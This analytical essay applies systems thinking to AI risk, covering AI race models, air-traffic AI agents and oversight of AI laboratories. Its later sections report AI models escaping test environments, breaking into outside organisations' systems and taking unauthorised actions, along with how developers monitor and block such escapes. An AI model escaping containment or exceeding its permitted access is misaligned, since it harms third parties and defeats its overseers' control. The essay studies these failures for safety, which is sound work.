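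He is right that a regulator should expect these responses. But once the regulator has thought of splitting, an ordinary model can include it, just as the ladder calculation included milk crates. The responses also don't necessarily mean the rule fails. Somebody has to measure how much of the harm moves, as with Peltzman's study of car safety. Paz does recommend simulating a rule before adopting it, which would at least force its designers to write down the responses they expect.

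### Many AI systems at once

Jervis's point about safe components and unsafe systems applies most directly to AI agents, programs that act on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Testing one agent at a time can miss all three.

Ten trading programs might each sell at a different point, the first when the price has fallen by 1%, the second when it has fallen by 2%, and so on, with each sale lowering the price by another percentage point. Any one program tested alone would deepen a 1% fall to at most 2%, but all ten together would deepen it to 11%, because each sale triggers the next. Real trading systems have produced "flash crashes", in which, Dafoe notes, trillions of dollars in value can disappear in minutes. He also raises the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated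 systems escalate a crisis faster than people can manage it.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) starts from Perrow. Companies and governments are adding AI agents to systems that were already complicated and tightly coupled, so Jackson thinks we should assume that some damaging accidents will happen however good the precautions are. He also argues that long-run competition depends on each country's benefit from AI minus its losses from accidents, so a careful latecomer can overtake a careless leader. For example, if both gain 100 units a year from AI, but the leader loses 40 a year to accidents and the latecomer loses 20, a latecomer that starts two years behind catches up in year eight (60 × 8 = 80 × 6).

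This would give rivals a selfish reason to be careful, which would counter the race to cut corners. But it works only to the extent that an accident hurts the country that causes it more than it hurts that country's rivals.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out, a disaster hurts both rivals equally. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. The model works like this:

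1. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.
2. In each period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology at or below its own level.
3. The most powerful version a state can deploy is the likeliest to win the race and also the likeliest to cause a disaster. A version one level below is weaker and safer. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.
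4. The race ends when somebody wins or causes a disaster. Winning costs nothing, a disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs something in between, which they call enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25% chance per period of moving up. A version one level below a state's limit has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys it. Stafford and colleagues then vary the risk of the most powerful version. Where several outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its strategy alone, they take the least dangerous. With their other values unchanged, the overall chance of disaster works out as follows:

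| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the rivals do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version. | about 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | about 10% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version. | about 16% |
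| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version. | about 6% |

Cutting the risk from 25% to 15% makes each deployment of the powerful version safer, but it makes the race as a whole about four times as dangerous. The states' behaviour changes when the risk falls to about 20%, and again at about 17%. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%, because the higher risk had frightened both states into holding back.

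The effect depends mainly on the rivals avoiding the riskiest version to begin with. Once they are using it, as they are at 15%, further safety improvements help rather than backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that bitter rivals reach this stage sooner because they take the risk earlier. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, although more enmity never makes the race safer.

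Safer technology can also increase harm because people use it more often. Suppose that the chance of harm per deployment falls from 2% to 1%, while the number of deployments rises from 10 to 30:

expected harms before = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

expected harms after = 30 × 0.01 = 0.3

These figures are invented. The break-even point is a doubling of deployments, to 20. The race model does not include this effect, because its states switch to riskier versions rather than run more copies of the same one. A regulator would need evidence of which versions people choose to assess the switch to riskier versions, and of how many copies they deploy to assess the effect of added deployments.

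Another surprising result of the model is that a bitter rival has the strongest reason to gamble when it is fairly capable and slightly behind, because it can then win only by cutting corners. A state that is far behind tends to give up, while one that has drawn level can be careful and still win. If this carries over to AI, export controls that leave a hostile rival just behind could be more dangerous than controls that leave it far behind, or than no controls at all.

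Stafford and colleagues needed only ordinary game theory to get these results, and their thresholds are more precise than anything in *System Effects*. Jervis's observation that strategies depend on the strategies of others would give us a reason to look for such an effect, but not a way to predict when it will occur.

Jervis's work is more useful for explaining what the states believe. In the model, each state sees exactly how much the other knows. Real governments have to guess, and Jervis spent much of his career studying how they guess wrong. Stafford and colleagues also find cases in which each state holds back only if it expects the other to, so the race can be careful or reckless depending on what the states expect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, saying that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only "if it turns out our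 adversaries do". If each government thinks this way and wrongly believes that the other has started, both will start, and each will take the other's response as proof that it was right. As with the domino theory, acting on the belief removes the evidence against it. A game theorist can build uncertainty into a model but still needs evidence about how leaders form their beliefs, and Jervis's historical work provides some.

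### Two invented cases

We can also try Jervis's account on two simple cases, one about programming and one about a rule. Both cases and their figures are invented.

In the first, AI lets a company's programmers write code three times as fast, but the company releases only 25% more software. The result looks like a system effect because a large change in one part makes a small difference to the whole.

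A simple bottleneck can explain it, though. Suppose that writing code used to take 30% of the work on a release and is now three times as fast, while testing, review and everything else take as long as before. The time per release falls to 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 of what it was, which allows 25% more releases. This calculation involves no feedback, and an economist would have predicted the pattern. Jervis would lead us to ask whether the extra code changes the reviewing itself. If tired reviewers start to skim, the software should get worse over time, and if they fall behind, releases per unit of code should keep falling. Neither effect follows from the bottleneck alone. We can't tell which is happening from the speed of writing and the number of releases, but we could from records of defects and review times over several months.

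In the second case, researchers post papers on a preprint server before journals review them. They use AI to write more papers, and submissions grow by 3% a month. When monthly submissions reach 20,000, the server's managers limit each author to two papers a month. The next month, the server receives 20,700.

The figures don't show that the rule backfired. At the old rate of growth, the managers could have expected 20,600 submissions without a cap. The remaining 100 could be ordinary variation. Submissions might also have risen further without the cap.

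Jervis would expect researchers to get around the rule, perhaps by having a co-author submit the third paper or by posting it on another server, as would any economist who has studied quotas. Less obviously, the cap may change what researchers consider normal, so that people who used to submit one paper a month begin to aim for two. If the cap only restrains people, most of those who now submit exactly two papers a month should have submitted more before. If many of them used to submit fewer, and the number of people making that increase has grown faster than it did before the cap, the rule may have encouraged some of the growth that the managers wanted to slow.

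## What does Vaughan's account show about AI that many organisations run and oversee?

At least one study of AI cites *Dead Reckoning*. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched and interviewed British air traffic controllers to find out what the controllers would need from AI tools. They cite Vaughan's findings that controllers depend on trusting one another and that each "watch" (a group that works the same shifts together) has its own way of handling traffic and using its equipment, and they found the same in Britain. They don't use her argument about how outside conditions reach the workplace. They also write that trust in technology was not a significant issue in her study, which they date to 1998–2003. Those dates leave out her return in 2017, when automated equipment was among the main problems at Boston.

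People writing about AI probably cite Vaughan's Challenger book more often than *Dead Reckoning*, since "normalisation of deviance" has become a common phrase for slipping standards, though this is an impression rather than a citation count. The Challenger book explains a failure, while *Dead Reckoning* explains how workers keep a system safe when outside conditions disrupt their work.

### AI agents take the trainees' exam

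Project Bluebird is the most direct test of Vaughan's prediction that technology will probably never replace controllers. It is a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's "digital twin", a detailed simulation of British upper airspace built to train and test AI agents. The partners hope eventually to have an agent shadow live traffic without directing it.

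In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two of the project's agents a version of the exam that ends NATS's five-month basic course. One, Hawk, follows rules its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, plots a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths until they are safe and efficient. Neither is a large language model, so the results don't show how well one would do.

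The exam worked like this:

1. The agent controlled three simulated half-hours of traffic in a fictional sector, using exercises that its developers could not practise on.
2. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on a four-point scale for each skill, and wrote down the reasons.
3. A certified assessor read the reports together and marked each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory mark in every skill to pass.

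| Agent and date of exam | Skills marked satisfactory | Skills marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Three half-hours is a small sample, but the grades are not arbitrary. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the instructors agreed about as much on agents as on trainees.

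The agents failed on safety even though they never let two aircraft get too close, which in this course means within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For example, two airliners 40 mies apart at the same height, flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, close at 15 miles a minute and will break the five-mile limit in 2 minutes 20 seconds. An agent that turns one after a minute will keep them apart, but if the pilot misses the call, only 80 seconds remain to put it right. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction gets through, such as holding one 1,000 feet lower until they have passed. The assessor counted six times that Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

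Both agents would have scored full marks on a simple count of near misses. It took experienced instructors to see the fault, which fits Vaughan's view that much of controllers' knowledge is in their shared practice. But the instructors could also write some of that knowledge down. In January they complained that Hawk's plans were short-term and that some aircraft left the sector at the wrong height. The developers changed Hawk's rules, and by August it planned ahead and every aircraft left at the agreed height. This is a reason to doubt the "never" in Vaughan's prediction, at least for skills that an instructor can describe.

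Vaughan's prediction rests mainly on the interpretation required in handovers, which the exam didn't cover. Carvell and colleagues fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and excluded negotiation with a neighbour to resolve a conflict. The agents sent instructions through software, so they never had to judge a pilot's tone of voice. A satisfactory mark for coordination therefore shows that the aircraft left as agreed, but not what Hawk would do if the next controller answered "unable". Because the exam didn't test Vaughan's boundary work, the results neither confirm nor refute her prediction.

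A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, is meant to fix the safety fault. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it to simulate the next hour of traffic every few seconds, allowing for wind, slow pilots and 15 minutes of lost radio contact, and to reject any plan that brings two aircraft too close. They have tested it only in simplified scenarios. It also needs aircraft to follow fixed satellite-guided lanes, spaced so that aircraft in neighbouring lanes stay apart. Mallard's designers would thus change the airspace to suit the technology, the reverse of what the controllers did at Boston. That could well make most flights safer, but Vaughan's worry about automation concerned the aircraft that leave the standard route.

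Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the simulation is accurate enough for its intended uses. It also covers high-altitude civil traffic and can mostly leave out helicopters, so success in it would give us little evidence about a tower like Washington's.

### How controllers decide what to trust

For the 2025 study, Procter and Rouncefield observed two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at the training college. The controllers trusted their tools, but not completely. One said that "at least half" of the possible conflicts flagged by a warning tool were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between safe and unsafe reliance "trust contours".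 They conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect if controllers can learn where it goes wrong.

In a later paper, Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe three kinds of trust:

- **Colleagues.** With a familiar, experienced colleague, a controller may use shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken. With a newcomer, the same controller is more formal and spells things out.
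- **The institution.** Controllers who don't know each other well can still rely on the training and qualification that each has gone through.
- **Tools.** Controllers compare one tool with another and check the cases in which they or their colleagues have seen it fail. Their training tells them never to rely solely on a tool.

These findings resemble Vaughan's account of shared local knowledge, but the 2026 paper doesn't cite her. Both papers draw on British studies of control rooms from the early 1990s, so their support for what she saw in New England seems largely independent. Both are small studies within Project Bluebird, and the controllers were talking about their existing tools, so the studies don't show how they would treat an AI agent.

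Procter and Rouncefield consider two ways of using such an agent. It could recommend instructions to a controller, who accepts or rejects them, or it could run the sector while a controller supervises and steps in when necessary. They cite several studies warning that supervisors may lose their skill through lack of practice. British controllers already have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified.

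Hours alone may not be enough. In an invented example, a controller gives 40 instructions an hour, or 560 in 14 hours. If she instead supervises an agent that gets 99% of them right, she has to correct about six. Checking the others still takes some judgement, but she no longer works out what to do from scratch. A regulator would have to decide whether supervising counts towards the 14 hours. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles and keeping up their hands-on work.

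A further difficulty, which they don't discuss, is that controllers learn a tool's weak points by working with it for a long time, and an update can change them. Hawk's behaviour changed a good deal between January and August 2025, so a controller who had learned to watch its exit heights would have been watching for the wrong fault by the autumn.

### A failure between a laboratory and its contractor

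The rest of this section applies Vaughan's account to a case she did not study, involving an AI laboratory. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses outside partners to build some tests of their hacking skills. On four occasions in such tests, models reached the real internet and broke into the systems of outside organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the first three incidents happened. Anthropic's evaluation partner, Irregular, ran the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and says that neither company knew about it. Nobody was watching these tests closely enough to stop them. In *Improving our alignment and security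 efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration.

The discovery started outside the company:

- On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
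- On 23 July, Anthropic began to search its records, which covered 141,006 test runs, and stopped its cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents by the next day.
- On 27 July, it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two that it could reach had noticed nothing.
- In August, while its staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

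In September, Anthropic reported that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It now thought the models' own conduct was also at fault, and that it had given too much weight to what the models said they believed.

Anthropic and Irregular had no step for confirming that the network was closed, like the acceptance step in an air traffic handover. In August, Anthropic asked its partners to adopt new practices that include one. Partners should verify the isolation before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and have a monitor that can end the run. This is roughly what Vaughan means by repair, but it came from the company at the centre and went to every partner.

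The same post describes a problem in training that is closer to what Vaughan found at the FAA. She shows that aeroplanes improved quickly while the ground system, which depended on government money, lagged behind. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks from which its models learn, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. British controllers also learn to dismiss warnings, but they usually find out within minutes if they dismiss the wrong one.

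It is less clear how far this confirms Vaughan's account. She traces trouble from outside conditions down to individual employees' work, whereas Anthropic's posts begin inside the company. They show that work moved faster than checking, but not whether competitors, investors or something else set that pace. They are also the company's own account. Anthropic chose a "blameless" style of review, which may make staff more willing to admit mistakes but leaves out who misunderstood what.

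### What an outside evaluator could see

A METR review shows how much outside oversight depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, could not investigate for themselves, and called their review relatively lightweight. The internal report included examples that the public version left out, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

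Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Still, these rights make the review a weaker check than the heterarchy Vaughan describes, in which a controller can object to what a facility does without that facility's permission.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced new terms, under which a METR team would get access like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

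The public did not get the same access to evidence as METR. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This does show a link of the kind Vaughan looks for, since competition outside the company determined what an evaluator could publish. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says could be read in several ways.

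Regulators play a smaller part in overseeing AI than they do in aviation. After the Washington collision, a public body investigated and named the FAA's failures among the causes. Anthropic's July report mentions telling its partner, the victims and the software registry that one of the models had used, but does not mention telling a regulator. METR is investigating the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but it has that access only because Anthropic agreed to give it.

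### Where the comparison with controllers breaks down

Controllers in Vaughan's study had shared training, standard tasks, a union and rapid feedback. AI developers and evaluators have much less of each.

British trainee controllers take a course based on legal requirements, and their instructors can recognise an unsafe plan even when nothing has gone wrong. When controllers argue over a handover, they still agree on what five miles means. AI evaluation has no comparable established practice. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there are standards to audit against.

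The difference in people's power to object is one of degree. Many Anthropic employees spoke up by signing a letter asking for coordination on the pace of AI development, and METR can now disclose when the company has redacted its work. The American controllers' union had a legal right to help design changes, but even that did not get the helicopter route in Washington moved.

The two differ most in feedback. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the others for about three. The damage was in other people's systems, and the owners hadn't noticed it either. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. This should shorten the delay in noticing failures of that kind, but it won't help much with failures that nobody has thought to monitor.

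One AI model can also be at work in thousands of organisations at once, a problem Vaughan's controllers did not face. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 control rooms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about two rooms fail each day, and their neighbours can hold traffic until they recover. Now suppose all 200 use the same agent, and on one day in a hundred it has a fault that none of them catches. The average is still two failures a day, but all 200 rooms fail on the same day, and no neighbour can take the traffic.

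The same connection also spreads good repairs faster. The Boston merger took years to fix, and its lessons then had to reach other facilities one by one. A developer can correct a model for everybody in a day. But a central rule may not suit every place, as the FAA found. Anthropic now tells its partners to keep hacking tests off the internet by default. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. A rule against internet access would have prevented that only if the institute had given up the kind of test it wanted to run.

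Organisations can still limit what a model can access, choose which tasks to give it and decide who checks the results. But most of them can't change the model, or stop an update from making their knowledge of its faults obsolete. Developers could keep the old version available while each organisation's staff learn the new one, but if the update fixes a dangerous fault, that fault remains in use for as long as the old version does.
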